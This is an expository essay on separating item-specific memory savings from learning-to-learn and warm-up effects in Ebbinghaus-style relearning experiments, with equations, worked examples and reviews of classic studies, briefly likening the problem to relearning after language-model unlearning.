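# Distinguishing Item-Specific Savings from Learning-to-Learn and Warm-Up Effects

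## What does a savings score measure, and how can general practice inflate it?

People usually relearn forgotten material faster than they learned it the first time. Psychologists call the reduction in time or trials *savings*, and since the 1880s they have used it to look for memories too weak for a person to recall. But the second learning may be faster because some memory of the old material survived, or because the learner has become better at learning material of that sort. The part of the savings that comes from the surviving memory is *item-specific savings*. To isolate it, a researcher needs to know how fast the same person, on the same occasion, would learn something new.

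A similar problem arises in language models. Developers sometimes use a process called unlearning to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, but a short round of further training can bring the lost knowledge back. This may be because the knowledge was never removed, or because the model learns quickly. Researchers studying human memory faced the same question much earlier, when they measured savings as a ratio between two learning times.

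### A list learned, forgotten and learned again

Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment that began this line of work, with Dros as the only subject. Each list had 104 nonsense syllables in eight rows of thirteen. He repeated each row softly, at 150 beats a minute, until he could recite it once from memory without a mistake, and then moved on to the next. He learned one list in 1,670 seconds. A day later he relearned it to the same standard in 1,105 seconds.

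If L is the time for the first learning and R the time for relearning, the savings score is

Q = (L − R) / L

For Dros's list, the savings score is 565/1,670, or 34%. A learner who takes as long to relearn the list as to learn it scores 0%, and one who still knows it perfectly scores 100%.

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the savings score in *Memory* (1885) to measure differences in memory that ordinary tests miss. A person either can or cannot reproduce a poem, so a recall test does not distinguish a poem forgotten just now from one forgotten years ago. Ebbinghaus imagined someone who learns a poem by heart and half a year later can recall at most a few fragments. This person would relearn the poem faster than they first learned it, and the score measures the amount of work saved.

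Ebbinghaus took a savings score to measure a *residual trace*, whatever remains of a particular item after a person can no longer produce it on a test. He wrote of "hidden but yet existent dispositions" that further study strengthens until the pieces join up again. Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, describe the trace as too weak for recall. They point out that if relearning can reveal traces that recall and recognition tests both miss, then memories vary in strength even below the threshold of retrieval. If it cannot, a memory might be either present at full strength or absent.

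Ebbinghaus used series of thirteen syllables and found savings of 58% after 19 minutes, 34% after a day and about a fifth after a month. Even a perfectly remembered list takes time to recite, so he adjusted the formula slightly by subtracting the recitation time (85 seconds for two recitations of eight series) from L before dividing.

In the poem example, Ebbinghaus wrote that relearning takes less time than the first learning did, and also less than it would *now* take to learn a similar poem of the same length. These two baselines are equal only if the person learns new poems at the same speed as half a year earlier.

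### Ways of relearning faster without remembering

Several things can change that speed. The most obvious is familiarity with the task. Someone who has never memorised nonsense syllables to a beat has to work out how to group them, when to stop reading and try reciting, and what to do after a mistake. This adds trials to the first list but not to the relearning session. Suppose a beginner spends four trials learning the procedure and sixteen learning the list itself. A month later, the beginner has forgotten the whole list and needs the same sixteen trials to relearn it. The savings score is (20 − 16)/20, or 20%, all of it due to knowing the procedure.

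Murre and Dros suspect this sort of distortion in Radossawljewitsch's 1907 study of forgetting. His subjects had no practice phase, and they completed all the lists for the five-minute retention interval, then all those for the twenty-minute interval, and so on. They were therefore still getting used to the materials during the short intervals, and Murre and Dros think this probably affected the shape of his forgetting curve. Dros, by contrast, went through 33 practice lists before his own experiment began.

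*Learning-to-learn* is a lasting improvement in learning new material, gained by practice on other material of the same kind. Besides knowing the rules, a practised learner may have better strategies and avoid errors that novices make. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) reports a probable instance. Denis Cousineau, a co-author, had spent 74 hour-long sessions in 1998 and 1999 searching displays for particular unfamiliar shapes. After 22 years he did fifteen sessions with the old shapes and then fifteen with new ones. He had to learn to search for the new shapes afresh, but he did better with them than he originally had with the old ones, and Maxcey and colleagues attribute the gain to general learning of the task. Because the new shapes came straight after the retraining on the old ones, the data do not show how much of that gain had lasted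 the 22 years.

*Warm-up* is the short-lived improvement within a session that comes from having just done the task or something like it. Suppose a person learns a list on Monday without warming up, then relearns it on Tuesday after twenty minutes of practice on other lists. That practice gives them an advantage on Tuesday that doesn't depend on what they learned on Monday. The advantage would disappear after a night's rest, whereas learning-to-learn would remain. Warm-up also varies with the material. Raffetto reports in *Response and Associative Learning in Warmup* that it appeared when people learned three-letter strings for free recall (recall in any order), but not when they learned words.

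Each of these effects can lower R relative to L even when no memory of the list remains. *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure of memory performance* (Murre and Chessa, 2023) gives this as one reason psychologists gave up the measure. It cites a 1985 review by Thomas Nelson, who noted that subjects need a great deal of experience with nonsense syllables and the procedure before their performance stops improving.

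### Why savings can equal the fraction retained

Murre and Chessa nonetheless defend the score, and their argument is short enough to give in full. They treat a memory as having a strength, a single number that rises while a person studies and declines afterwards. Study adds strength at a constant rate, ν. A learner who needs time L to reach the criterion, say one perfect recitation, has by then built up a strength of νL. After a delay only a fraction f of this is left, so the strength is νLf. Relearning for a time R adds νR, and it ends when the strength is back where it was:

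νL = νLf + νR

The rate ν multiplies every term and drops out, which leaves L = Lf + R. Rearranged, this is

(L − R) / L = f

The left side is Q. On these assumptions, a savings score of 34% means that 34% of the original strength survived the delay. Murre and Chessa first derive this for a trace that declines as a power of time, then show that the form of the decline makes no difference.

They call the measure "pure" because the result depends only on f. The score should be the same whether the learner studied to 30% correct or to 100%, and whether the memory began strong or weak. Recall, however, depends on the starting strength. If the probability of recall is the starting strength multiplied by f, well-learned material loses more percentage points in the first hours than poorly learned material, although both lose the same proportion of their strength.

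The model also predicts that, if strength grows in proportion to study, each second of reading on the first day should save a constant amount of time on the second. Murre and Chessa checked this against Ebbinghaus's data. He had read sets of six sixteen-syllable series a fixed number of times, from 8 to 64, and had learned them to the first errorless recitation 24 hours later. Murre and Chessa took the constant, 0.337, from his separate forgetting experiment, and the time for an unread set, 1,270 seconds, from his records. The straight line these values gave accounted for 99.75% of the variance in his relearning times without being fitted to them.

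That is good evidence for linear learning within the range Ebbinghaus tested, in one very practised man. Beyond that range, the relationship stops being linear. He repeated some twelve-syllable series about four times as often as a first recitation required. By his estimate of how much work each repetition saved a day later, he should have been able to recite them the next day without relearning, but he still needed about 35% of the original effort.

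### When the learning rate changes between sessions

The rate ν cancels in this derivation only because it is the same on both occasions. Learning-to-learn and warm-up are changes in ν. Murre and Chessa's equations do not include such a change, so the extension that follows is an addition to their published model.

Let the learner work at rate ν in the first session and gν in the second. A g of 1.25 means that each minute of study now achieves 25% more than it did before, and a g below 1 means that learning has slowed. The condition for the end of relearning becomes

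νL = νLf + gνR

so that

R = L(1 − f) / g

Q = 1 − (1 − f) / g

Two people who each needed 20 trials to learn a list can get the same savings score for different reasons. If one retains nothing of the list (f = 0) but has become 25% faster at learning, relearning takes 20/1.25 = 16 trials and Q is 20%. If the other retains a fifth of the original strength and is no faster, relearning also takes 16 trials and Q is again 20%. Their learning times are identical, so they can't be used to tell which person remembered part of the list.

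When both things happen, with f = 0.2 and g = 1.25, relearning takes 12.8 trials and the score rises to 36%, almost double the true retention of 20%. General practice inflates the score by (1 − f)(1 − 1/g). With g at 1.25, that adds 20 percentage points when nothing is retained, 16 when a fifth is retained and only 4 when four fifths are. The error is largest for faint traces, which are the ones researchers use savings to detect.

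At long delays, as f shrinks towards zero, Q approaches 1 − 1/g and stays there for as long as the general improvement lasts. A forgetting curve that levels off above zero could therefore reflect lasting memory of the old lists or a lasting skill at learning lists. For skill alone to produce Ebbinghaus's one-month savings of about 21%, he would have had to become roughly 27% faster at learning new lists over the month. He had spent a long time learning and relearning lists before the experiment, so an improvement of that size is not very plausible for him, though it might be for a novice.

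A g below 1 produces the opposite mistake. If a fifth of the strength remains but fatigue, or interference from other lists, cuts the learning rate to 0.8 of what it was, relearning takes 20 × 0.8/0.8 = 20 trials. That is as many as the first learning took, so Q is zero even though a trace remains.

Ebbinghaus noticed this kind of slowing in himself. His mental vigour declined later in the day, so series he had learned in the morning took extra work to relearn in the evening. According to Murre and Dros, he reduced his evening times by 13% to make them comparable with the morning ones. That corresponds to a g of 0.87, at which a retained fraction of 36% gives a savings score of 26%.

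Dros also slowed down over weeks. His time to learn a list rose by an average of 2.67 seconds per day of the experiment, perhaps because of fatigue or interference from earlier lists. Over a 31-day interval that adds about 83 seconds to an average first learning time of 1,684 seconds, which makes g roughly 0.95. Two of his ten lists at this interval took longer to relearn than to learn, one going from 1,440 seconds to 1,510 and the other from 1,650 to 1,760, so their savings scores were negative. The equal-rate model doesn't allow negative scores, because retention can't fall below zero, so chance variation or slower learning must account for them.

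Murre and Dros corrected for the trend and obtained savings of 0.137 at 31 days, which they contrast with an uncorrected 0.041. This contrast overstates the effect of the correction, because 0.041 matches their counts of repetitions (29.44 to learn, 28.23 to relearn), while their average times in seconds give 0.090 before correction. Even so, a slowdown of about 5% had reduced Dros's measured savings by around a third.

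### Adding new items to the second session

Correcting for g by means of a trend line works only if the trend is steady. A more direct way is to measure the present learning rate with a *new-item control*: items the person has never learned, studied in the same session as the old ones. If they are as difficult as the old items were at first, they would have taken L then, and they take

N = L / g

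now. Dividing the relearning time by N instead of L gives

R / N = [L(1 − f) / g] ÷ [L / g] = 1 − f

and hence 1 − R/N = f. The general factor has gone, whether it was a speed-up or a slowdown. The cases worked out above then look like this, with L = 20 trials throughout.

| Retained fraction f | Rate change g | Relearning, R | New items, N | Q = 1 − R/L | 1 − R/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 16 | 16 | 20% | 0% |
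| 0.2 | 1 | 16 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 12.8 | 16 | 36% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 20 | 25 | 0% | 20% |

This is the second baseline in Ebbinghaus's poem example, the similar poem learned now. He used this kind of baseline in his experiment on repetitions, where he defined savings by comparison with "a similar but entirely new series" and took 1,270 seconds, the average of 53 tests, as the time needed to learn a new set. In the forgetting experiment, he used each list's own first learning time and relied on long practice, among other precautions, to keep his learning speed constant.

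Task familiarity cancels out in the same way, even though it may remove a fixed number of trials without changing the learning rate. The beginner who spent four trials on the procedure and sixteen on the list would now need sixteen for either a new list or the forgotten one, so the score would be 1 − 16/16 = 0.

The cancellation depends on the old and new items being equally hard. If the new ones are 25% harder, a learner who retains nothing takes 20 trials for the old list and 25 for the new, and the comparison gives a false saving of 20%. Chance differences between lists average out over many lists, but a selection effect would not. Items that a person has failed to recall are likely to be harder than average. New items drawn from the general stock would then be easier than the old ones, which could hide a real memory trace. Groninger and Groninger, following a method of Nelson's, dealt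 with this by exchanging partners among the forgotten number–noun pairs, so that only the links were new.

Old and new items must also share the same g. Warm-up builds during a session, so the order of study matters. Suppose a learner who retains nothing studies the new items first, before warming up, and then learns the old ones 25% faster. The comparison again gives 20% savings. If the learner instead retains a fifth of the strength and studies the old items first, it gives zero. When Maxcey and colleagues retested a man on word sequences from his youth, whichever words came first in a session had an advantage. They put the original sequence first on one day and a scrambled one first on the other, and averaged the two. Mixing old and new items at random within one list serves the same purpose. The two sets must also be the same kind of material, because Raffetto found that warm-up can help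 with letter strings and not with words.

The remaining requirement is linear learning. Nelson argued that savings scores of different sizes are comparable only if learning proceeds linearly with trials or time, and Murre and Chessa call this the most troubling of Nelson's objections. In an invented example, each trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap to perfect strength, so early trials add much more than late ones, and the criterion is the strength reached after 20 trials. A person who keeps a quarter of that strength then saves 12%, one who keeps half saves 27%, and one who keeps three quarters saves 51%. Someone comparing the last two scores would conclude that one person had retained nearly twice as much as the other, when the real ratio is three to two.

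Comparing old items with new ones does not correct this. If general practice makes each trial as effective as 1.25 earlier ones, it shortens the learning of old and new items by the same proportion, and g still cancels. The person who kept half the strength scores 27% whatever the value of g. When learning is nonlinear, a score above zero is still evidence of a trace, but its size is the share of the study that the person need not repeat, which can be well below the share of the strength that survived.

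## How much do people gain from practice and warm-up alone?

When a person learns several unrelated lists in succession, any speed-up on the later lists must be general, because no trace of them exists beforehand. William James tried something like this in 1890, measuring how long it took to memorise passages of Hugo and Tennyson before and after training on other passages. According to Knight (1974), in *Meaningfulness and Degree of First-List Learning as Related to Transfer*, James found little if any improvement. Experimenters who used less familiar material found a good deal more.

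### One unrelated list after another

Ward (1937) had people learn sixteen successive lists of twelve nonsense syllables in a fixed order. They used the anticipation method, in which the learner tries to give each item just before the apparatus shows it. Later lists took less time to learn than earlier ones. Melton and Von Lackum (1941) obtained similar results with lists of pairs, where the learner sees the first member of each pair and has to supply the second. People learned one list a day for 28 days.

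Keppel, Postman and Zavortink (1968) had people learn 36 lists of ten word pairs, one every 48 hours. Warm-up disappears within two days, so the improvement across lists was learning-to-learn. It was rapid at first and then slowed, but Knight notes that it levelled off only after considerable practice.

An experiment by Schwartz and Leo Postman, who later reviewed the subject in *Experimental Analysis of Learning to Learn* (1970), shows more clearly how much people gain from a *single* earlier list (Postman and Schwartz, 1964). Some people first learned a practice list of either adjectives or three-letter strings, arranged either in pairs or in a fixed order. They then learned a new list of adjectives. Control groups learned only the second list. Knight gives the mean number of trials each group needed to reach the criterion; the percentages below show the reduction relative to the control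 group.

| Practice list | New list of adjective pairs | New list of adjectives in fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.75 | 15.50 |
| Adjective pairs | 7.38 (56% fewer) | 12.44 (20% fewer) |
| Pairs with three-letter strings | 9.62 (43% fewer) | 11.44 (26% fewer) |
| Adjectives in fixed order | 11.25 (33% fewer) | 9.31 (40% fewer) |
| Three-letter strings in fixed order | 13.00 (22% fewer) | 9.75 (37% fewer) |

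People who had learned one list of adjective pairs learned a different one in less than half the usual number of trials. If they had already learned the second list and completely forgotten it, the same reduction in trials would have given a savings score of about 56%, well above the 34% that Ebbinghaus saved after a day. The reduction corresponds to a g of about 2.3 in the earlier equations. This figure combines warm-up with learning-to-learn and comes from comparing groups of people, but the invented 25% speed-up used earlier was still modest for a beginner.

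Every kind of practice helped with every kind of test, so much of what people gained was not tied to one procedure or material. But the gains were largest when the procedure stayed the same, as it does when someone relearns an old list. In relearning, the type of material is also the same as in the first session.

Some of the skills people gain from practice are quite specific. Thompson and Fritzler (1968) used pairs of two-letter strings. In some lists the two strings in each pair shared a letter, and in others they never did. When the first and second lists followed the same rule, people learned the second in an average of 8.8 or 10.8 trials, depending on the rule. When the rule changed, they needed 14.4 or 14.6. So a person who forgot every pair on a list but remembered how the pairs were built could still relearn the list faster.

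Postman, Keppel and Zacks (1968) tested whether people get better with practice at putting unfamiliar letter strings together. Their learners had to give a three-letter string in response to a digit. To control for warm-up, they gave the control group equal practice with pairs of digits and days of the week, which involved the same routine but no new strings. The group that had practised with letter strings then gave 12% to 33% more correct responses than the controls over ten trials on a new list. The advantage was largest, 31.1 correct responses against 23.4, when both the practice strings and the new ones were low in meaningfulness, like the nonsense syllables in the classic savings experiments.

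### Harlow's monkeys

The clearest case of a large general gain comes from animals. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys 344 problems, each with its own pair of objects, one of which had food under it. The monkey chose an object, saw whether the food was there, and had a few more trials with the same pair before moving on to the next.

A monkey can only guess on the first trial of a new problem, but the result gives it all the information it needs for the second, since it should repeat a rewarded choice and abandon an unrewarded one. Harlow's monkeys at first made almost no use of this information. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that they chose correctly on 52% of second trials over the first eight problems, when chance was 50%. Over the last 112 problems they were right more than 90% of the time, so they usually needed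 only one trial to solve a problem, where they had once needed many.

Harlow called this the formation of a learning set, which he defined as "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters" (quoted in Thomas, 2012, *Learning set formation and conceptualization*). The problems had no common solution, because a feature that marked the right object in one could mark the wrong object in the next. Medin explains that monkeys in such experiments get extensive practice at moving objects to find food before the problems begin, so they were not simply getting used to the apparatus.

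Monkeys remembered individual problems better than Harlow expected. He thought his monkeys would do little better than chance on the first trial if he repeated old problems. The first trial is a good test of memory for a specific problem because general skill cannot help a monkey choose between two objects it knows nothing about. Mason, Blazek and Harlow (1956) unintentionally repeated 90 problems after a month, and their young monkeys scored above chance on the first trials. Strong (1959) trained four monkeys extensively on 72 pairs of objects and found that they chose correctly about 90% of the time after 30 to 210 days.

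General skill and memory for particular items can therefore exist together, and the first two trials of this task help to separate them. Once a monkey can solve new problems after one trial, remembering an old problem can improve its performance on the second trial very little. A researcher who compared old and new problems only from the second trial onwards could easily miss what the monkeys remembered.

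In a 1966 dissertation that Medin discusses, Bessemer found that monkeys remembered objects well after a day, except on problems where their first choice in training had been wrong. Their preferences explained the difference. A monkey that likes one of the two objects will probably choose it in both training and the test, whether or not it remembers anything. If that object is the correct one, the choice looks like retention. When the experimenter assigns rewards at random, preferences cannot raise the average score above chance, but they can make memory look excellent on the half of the problems where the monkey's first choice was correct.

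### Gains that last and gains that fade

Thune (1951) separated improvement within a day from improvement across days. His learners studied three lists of ten adjective pairs on each of five days, fifteen different lists in all. They improved a great deal from the first list to the third within each day and much less from one day to the next. He attributed the gain within a day to warm-up and the gain between days to learning-to-learn.

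This division is slightly too simple, because a person can make both lasting and temporary improvements during a session. Comparing the first list of one day with the first list of the next gives a better estimate of the lasting improvement, since the learner hasn't warmed up either time.

In an earlier experiment, Thune (1950) held the total amount of practice constant and changed only its timing. Everyone practised a list of fifteen pairs for ten trials, divided between two days. One group did all ten on the first day, another did eight and then two, and so on up to a group that did all ten on the second. After ten minutes of sorting cartoons, everyone learned a new list. Groups that had done more of their practice on the second day did better on it.

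In *Warm-up effects in verbal learning* (1950), Hamilton measured how quickly this advantage fades. He used Thune's materials and procedure but varied the gap between the practice list and the new list from 8 seconds to 240 minutes. Knight reports that the advantage declined rapidly at first and more slowly later. Most of the benefit of warming up therefore disappears early, although Thune's results show that some remains after a ten-minute break.

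Other general gains last far longer. Sullivan, in *The Relation Between Intelligence and Transfer*, cites an experiment by Bunch (1936) in which practice on one set of problems still helped people with other problems 90 days later, with no significant loss of the benefit. Vernon (1954) reported such benefits more than six months after training. These tasks were more complex than list learning, so the durations may not apply to lists. Even so, a long interval before relearning may not remove every general advantage.

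Some of the apparent fading may also come from interference. McVaugh and Postman (1969) suspected that supposedly unrelated lists of the same material contain similar items, because they draw on a limited stock of adjectives or letters. Their learners practised adjective pairs or number–letter pairs, then learned a new list of the same or the other type after 3 minutes, 30 minutes or 48 hours. Performance fell markedly with the delay when the type stayed the same, with the greatest difference at 48 hours, but the benefit of practice largely persisted when the type changed.

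McVaugh and Postman concluded that people had kept their skill at learning lists, but that confusion with earlier items hid it. The improvement that Ward and others recorded could therefore understate how much better their learners had become, because the learners also had more old lists to confuse with each new one. In a savings experiment with many similar lists, the same confusion can slow relearning and offset some of the general gain.

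### Forgetting that comes from a cold start

If readiness for a task helps a person learn, losing it should hurt their performance when they return to old material. Arthur Irion based a theory of forgetting on this idea in *The Relation of "Set" to Retention* (1948). While learning a list, a person also settles into the task by sitting in a suitable position, looking at the right part of the apparatus and responding in time with it. Irion called this state a set. The person loses it during a rest, so their first attempts afterwards are poor even if the memories are intact. Psychologists call this temporary drop in performance a *warm-up decrement*.

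If his theory is right, an activity that restores the set but contains nothing from the list should bring back some of the apparently forgotten material. In his 1949 experiment, people learned pairs of adjectives and relearned them a day later. Just before relearning, some spent a short time naming colours shown on the same apparatus, and they did better at the start than those who did not. Naming colours can't teach anyone a pair of adjectives, so part of what the others seemed to have forgotten was still in memory.

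Irion's result concerns recall, but the same problem affects savings. Suppose that a warmed-up person needs 12 trials to learn a list, and that starting cold costs 3 more. After a delay they retain a third of the list's strength, so relearning it takes 8 trials if they are warm and 11 if they are cold. The score now depends on the order of events in each session:

| First learning | Relearning | Savings score |
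|---|---|---|
| Warm, 12 trials | Warm, 8 trials | 33% |
| Cold, 15 trials | Warm, 8 trials | 47% |
| Warm, 12 trials | Cold, 11 trials | 8% |
| Cold, 15 trials | Cold, 11 trials | 27% |

Warm-up can therefore make a modest memory look strong or nearly absent. In the second row, a person warms up only before relearning. In the third, a person learns a list at the end of a long session and relearns it first thing the next morning. Even when both sessions start cold, the score is slightly low because learning and relearning each include three warm-up trials that memory cannot eliminate.

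A warm-up task before relearning removes the third row's error. But if the first learning session began without a warm-up, adding one only before relearning creates the second row's error, so the task has to come before both sessions.

### Is warm-up a separate process?

Irion and Thune shared the older view that warm-up consists of temporary changes in posture and attention. Postman and Schwartz likewise described it as a matter of posture, pacing and familiarity with the setting. Learning-to-learn, by contrast, was an improvement in how people form associations.

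Thune's best evidence for the older view came from a second experiment, in which the practice task was guessing colours. This task involved no pairs to learn, yet people did better on a new list when they did the guessing immediately before it. Schwenn and Postman (1967) pointed out that Thune's colour guessers had already learned a list of pairs the day before, so they might have acquired a lasting skill then. That skill alone cannot explain why the timing of the guessing mattered, but the guessing could have helped them start using the skill again.

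Schwenn and Postman therefore gave people four or ten trials of either learning pairs or a number-guessing task with similar physical demands. A control group did neither. Everyone then learned a new list of ten adjective pairs. Those who had learned pairs did best, and four trials helped them as much as ten. The guessing task had no reliable effect in the first experiment. In a second experiment, ten trials of guessing helped somewhat, but four still did not.

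Getting used to the apparatus and its rhythm seems to help a little, but the effect takes a while to develop. Most of the benefit came from practice at forming associations, and it came quickly. Knight cautions that the two influences might strengthen each other when both are present. If so, the effect of guessing alone would be smaller than what warm-up contributes to a normal session.

Raffetto offered another argument against the older view that warm-up is a matter of posture and attention. On that view, warm-up should appear whenever a person learns one list after another at the same apparatus, but it was absent from the free recall of words. Raffetto suspected that people were instead warming up to the task of joining the letters of an unfamiliar string into a unit, which words don't require because they are already units.

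He tested the idea by dividing list learning into two stages: learning the items themselves, and learning which item goes with which. With three-letter strings, both stages involve joining things together, and he found warm-up in both, whether people learned pairs or a fixed order. With words in a fixed order, only the links between items are new, and he found warm-up in learning the links but not in learning the words. Koeppel and Raffetto (1969) had found the same with pairs of words.

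Posture seems unlikely to help a person with one stage of a task and not the other. Raffetto concluded that changes in posture are unimportant in verbal learning, and that warm-up and learning-to-learn are probably a single process. He proposed classifying the gains by how far apart the learning sessions are.

People can still get better at free recall in general, however. Postman, Burns and Hasher (1970), in *Studies of learning to learn*, trained people with either free recall or recall in a fixed order, then tested all of them on free recall. Both kinds of training produced comparable practice gains. When Thompson and Roenker (1971) used three lists of words that fell into categories, people started the second list at the level they had reached by the end of the first. Grouping words by category is also a skill, so this result fits Raffetto's idea that people improve when they can organise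 the material. Researchers therefore can't rule out general gains simply by using words.

If a single process produces the improvement, it is still unclear why so much of it disappears within hours. Interference of the kind McVaugh and Postman found explains this only partly, because its effect was clearest after two days, whereas Hamilton's learners lost the most in the early part of a four-hour range. A person might keep a skill for months yet need a few minutes to get back into using it, which would produce both the lasting gain and the brief one. The evidence that posture and attention alone contribute much is weak, but the short-lived gain is real whatever its cause, and its duration is what matters for measuring savings.

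### When a savings score is most at risk

The simplest design, in which a beginner learns one list and later relearns it, is also the most vulnerable to practice effects. Learning the list the first time gives practice that speeds up relearning, and Schwenn and Postman's result suggests that four trials are enough to provide much of the benefit. The problem is worse with unfamiliar material, because the learner has more skill to acquire. A few practice lists beforehand will reduce the problem but not remove it, since learners in Keppel, Postman and Zavortink's study kept improving for a long time.

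Practice beforehand does not remove the effect of warm-up, because even an expert has to warm up again in each session. This is a particular problem when an experimenter compares several intervals and some fall within the original session. A list relearned after twenty minutes benefits from warm-up that has mostly gone by the next day. Hamilton's learners had never seen their second list, so they had nothing to forget, yet their performance on it fell steeply and then more gradually as the gap grew. Forgetting curves usually have the same shape, so a steep early drop in savings may reflect loss of warm-up as well as loss of memory.

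## How did Ebbinghaus test whether his savings were specific?

General practice inflates a beginner's savings most, so Ebbinghaus carried out preliminary experiments for a long time before his main tests of 1879–80. By then he considered the period of increasing skill to be over. He trained himself again when he began a second round of tests in 1883, after a gap of more than three years, and he retrained for some days after shorter breaks.

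His records suggest that the training worked. In 55 tests spread over about nine months, he averaged 1,265 seconds to learn a set of six new sixteen-syllable lists. In 30 further tests with new sets, he again averaged 1,265 seconds.

His savings scores were steady too. If growing skill had inflated them, they should have been highest early on, when skill grows fastest. But in some tests before 1879 he saved 56% after 18 minutes, slightly less than the 58% he later saved after 19. His savings after a day were 33.7% in the first round of tests and 33.4% in the second. The lists differed in length, so these comparisons are rough, but they show no sign of a shrinking practice effect.

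Murre and Dros copied this precaution. Dros spent three weeks on 33 practice lists, relearning 14 of them after 20 minutes and learning the other 19 only once. In the experiment, they spread the lists for each interval over the whole period as far as they could, so that any remaining change in his speed would affect the intervals about equally. Radossawljewitsch took neither precaution, so Murre and Dros suspect that his forgetting curve is distorted. His participants were beginners, and they did the five-minute lists first. If they improved noticeably between learning and relearning those lists, the curve would start too high and forgetting would look steeper than it was.

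### Correcting for the time of day

Even with practice, Ebbinghaus's learning speed varied within a day. When the interval was a whole number of days, he could relearn a list at the same hour he had learned it. He couldn't do this for the one-hour and nine-hour intervals, so he adjusted the relearning times based on how long new lists took him at different hours. Eight lists took 1,027 seconds between 10 and 11 in the morning and 1,173 between 6 and 8 in the evening, not counting the final recitations. He therefore took 12% off the evening relearning times. (The 13% mentioned earlier comes from his manuscript of 1880.) He took 5% off the relearning times for the one-hour interval because his speed differed less between 10 and 12 o'clock.

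The evening correction raised his savings after nine hours from about 26% to 36%. Without it, he would have appeared to remember more after a full day, when he saved 34%, than after nine hours.

This method resembles a new-item control because it uses new lists to estimate how fast Ebbinghaus was learning at a given hour, but he had learned those lists on other days. He also thought he had too few tests for an exact correction, and warned that an inexact one could make the scores less reliable than the uncorrected ones. Heller, Mack and Seitz found no effect of the time of day in their German replication, which Murre and Dros describe, so the evening slowdown may have been peculiar to Ebbinghaus.

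He made no correction at the shortest interval. He started relearning almost as soon as he had finished learning, when he was more tired than at the start. But relearning went quickly, so the later lists had a shorter wait than the earlier ones, and he assumed that the shorter waits offset his fatigue. He did not account for warm-up, which would have favoured relearning.

### Old syllables in a new order

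These precautions could reduce general effects, but they couldn't show how much those effects still contributed to the savings. Ebbinghaus came closest to measuring this in an experiment he designed to test whether learning a list links each syllable only to the next one or also to later ones, as the philosopher Johann Friedrich Herbart had proposed.

Ebbinghaus learned six lists of sixteen syllables until he could recite each without a mistake. Twenty-four hours later he learned six lists made from the same syllables in a different order. In one version he skipped one syllable at a time, so a new list ran 1, 3, 5 and so on to 15, then 2, 4, 6 and so on to 16. In others he skipped two, three or seven at a time. If learning had linked only neighbouring syllables, the rearranged lists would take as long to learn as new ones. If it had also linked more distant syllables, he should save some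 time, but less the more syllables he skipped.

The rearranged lists were not perfectly comparable because they had different numbers of breaks, or steps between syllables that had originally been further apart than intended or in different lists. Each list had as many breaks as skipped syllables, so skipping one syllable made one of the fifteen steps a break, while skipping seven made seven of them breaks, with no old link between the syllables at those points.

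Ebbinghaus also raised the more serious objection that any time he saved on the rearranged lists might come from familiarity with the syllables rather than from the links between them, since he had repeated every syllable the day before. Some of the new lists also began or ended with the same syllable as an old one. He therefore added a fifth version, keeping the first and last syllable of each list in place and shuffling the other 84 at random among all six lists.

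He did eleven tests of each version. He saved an average of 152, 94, 78 and 42 seconds on lists that skipped one, two, three and seven syllables, respectively, and 12 seconds on the shuffled lists. He put the saving for lists in their original order at about 420 seconds, a figure he calculated from his usual saving of a third after 24 hours rather than measuring it in the same experiment.

### What the shuffled lists rule out

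When Ebbinghaus learned the shuffled lists on the second day, he had the same general advantages as when he relearned unchanged ones. He had learned six lists the day before, he was following the same procedure, and he had already seen all the syllables, so only their order was new. If practice, warm-up or familiar syllables had produced his usual saving of a third on unchanged lists, he should have saved about as much on the shuffled ones, but he saved about 1%.

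If nothing Ebbinghaus retained helped him learn the shuffled lists, a 1% saving means his learning rate changed by a factor, g, of about 1.01. To save a third of the work through general improvement alone, he would have had to become 50% faster overnight.

The shuffled lists measure only the combined effect of familiarity and practice. That would be enough to dismiss both if nothing had offset them, but interference might have. If a syllable still called up its old successor, the new one could have been harder to learn, which would have hidden a real benefit from familiar syllables. An unchanged list would have had that benefit without the interference. The experiment can't exclude this possibility, so the surviving links may account for a little less of the 420 seconds than the comparison suggests.

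Ebbinghaus had a simpler explanation for the lack of any familiarity effect. The syllables were already so familiar to him that another 32 repetitions made no noticeable difference. He drew all his lists from a stock of about 2,300 syllables and reused them when it ran out. The forgetting experiment alone would have taken him through the stock about seven times. A beginner has much more to gain from one earlier exposure to the syllables, and so might well learn a shuffled list faster.

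Ebbinghaus took the rearranged lists as evidence of links between distant syllables, but whether he was right is a separate question. Murdock (1985), in *The Contributions of Hermann Ebbinghaus*, acknowledges much evidence against the idea that people learn a list as a chain of links, though he thinks a different account of association might rescue it. For measuring savings, the mechanism matters less than whether the benefit depended on the old order, which it did. In ten further tests, Ebbinghaus also saved about 12% when he learned lists in reverse order.

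### Testing himself blind

As both experimenter and subject, Ebbinghaus worried about the "secret influence" of his own theories. A person who expects a certain result might unintentionally try a little harder on one list and relax on another. He avoided learning the exact results for as long as possible, but he thought the only sure remedy was to use a second person as the subject, one who asked no questions about the purpose of the work.

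The rearranged lists made this worry more pressing. Ebbinghaus had begun with no firm opinion about whether they would be easier, but as the results came in he started to find a saving natural. He might then have paid closer attention to those lists. He doubted that closer attention could explain the larger savings, or why they shrank so regularly as he skipped more syllables, in tests weeks or months apart. But it could perhaps explain the 42 seconds he saved when he skipped seven syllables.

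He therefore prepared 30 sheets, six for each version, with the original lists on the front and the rearranged ones on the back. He shuffled the sheets and put them away until he could no longer remember which syllables had gone into which version. He learned the front of each sheet one day and the back 24 hours later. He wrote down his times but did not compile them until he had finished all 30 sheets. The table gives the average saving in seconds for both sets of tests.

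| Order on the second day | First tests | Blind tests | Both combined | Share of first learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One syllable skipped | 152 | 110 | 137 ± 16 | 10.8% |
| Two skipped | 94 | 79 | 89 ± 18 | 7.0% |
| Three skipped | 78 | 64 | 73 ± 13 | 5.8% |
| Seven skipped | 42 | 40 | 42 ± 7 | 3.3% |
| Shuffled | 12 | −5 | 6 ± 13 | 0.5% |

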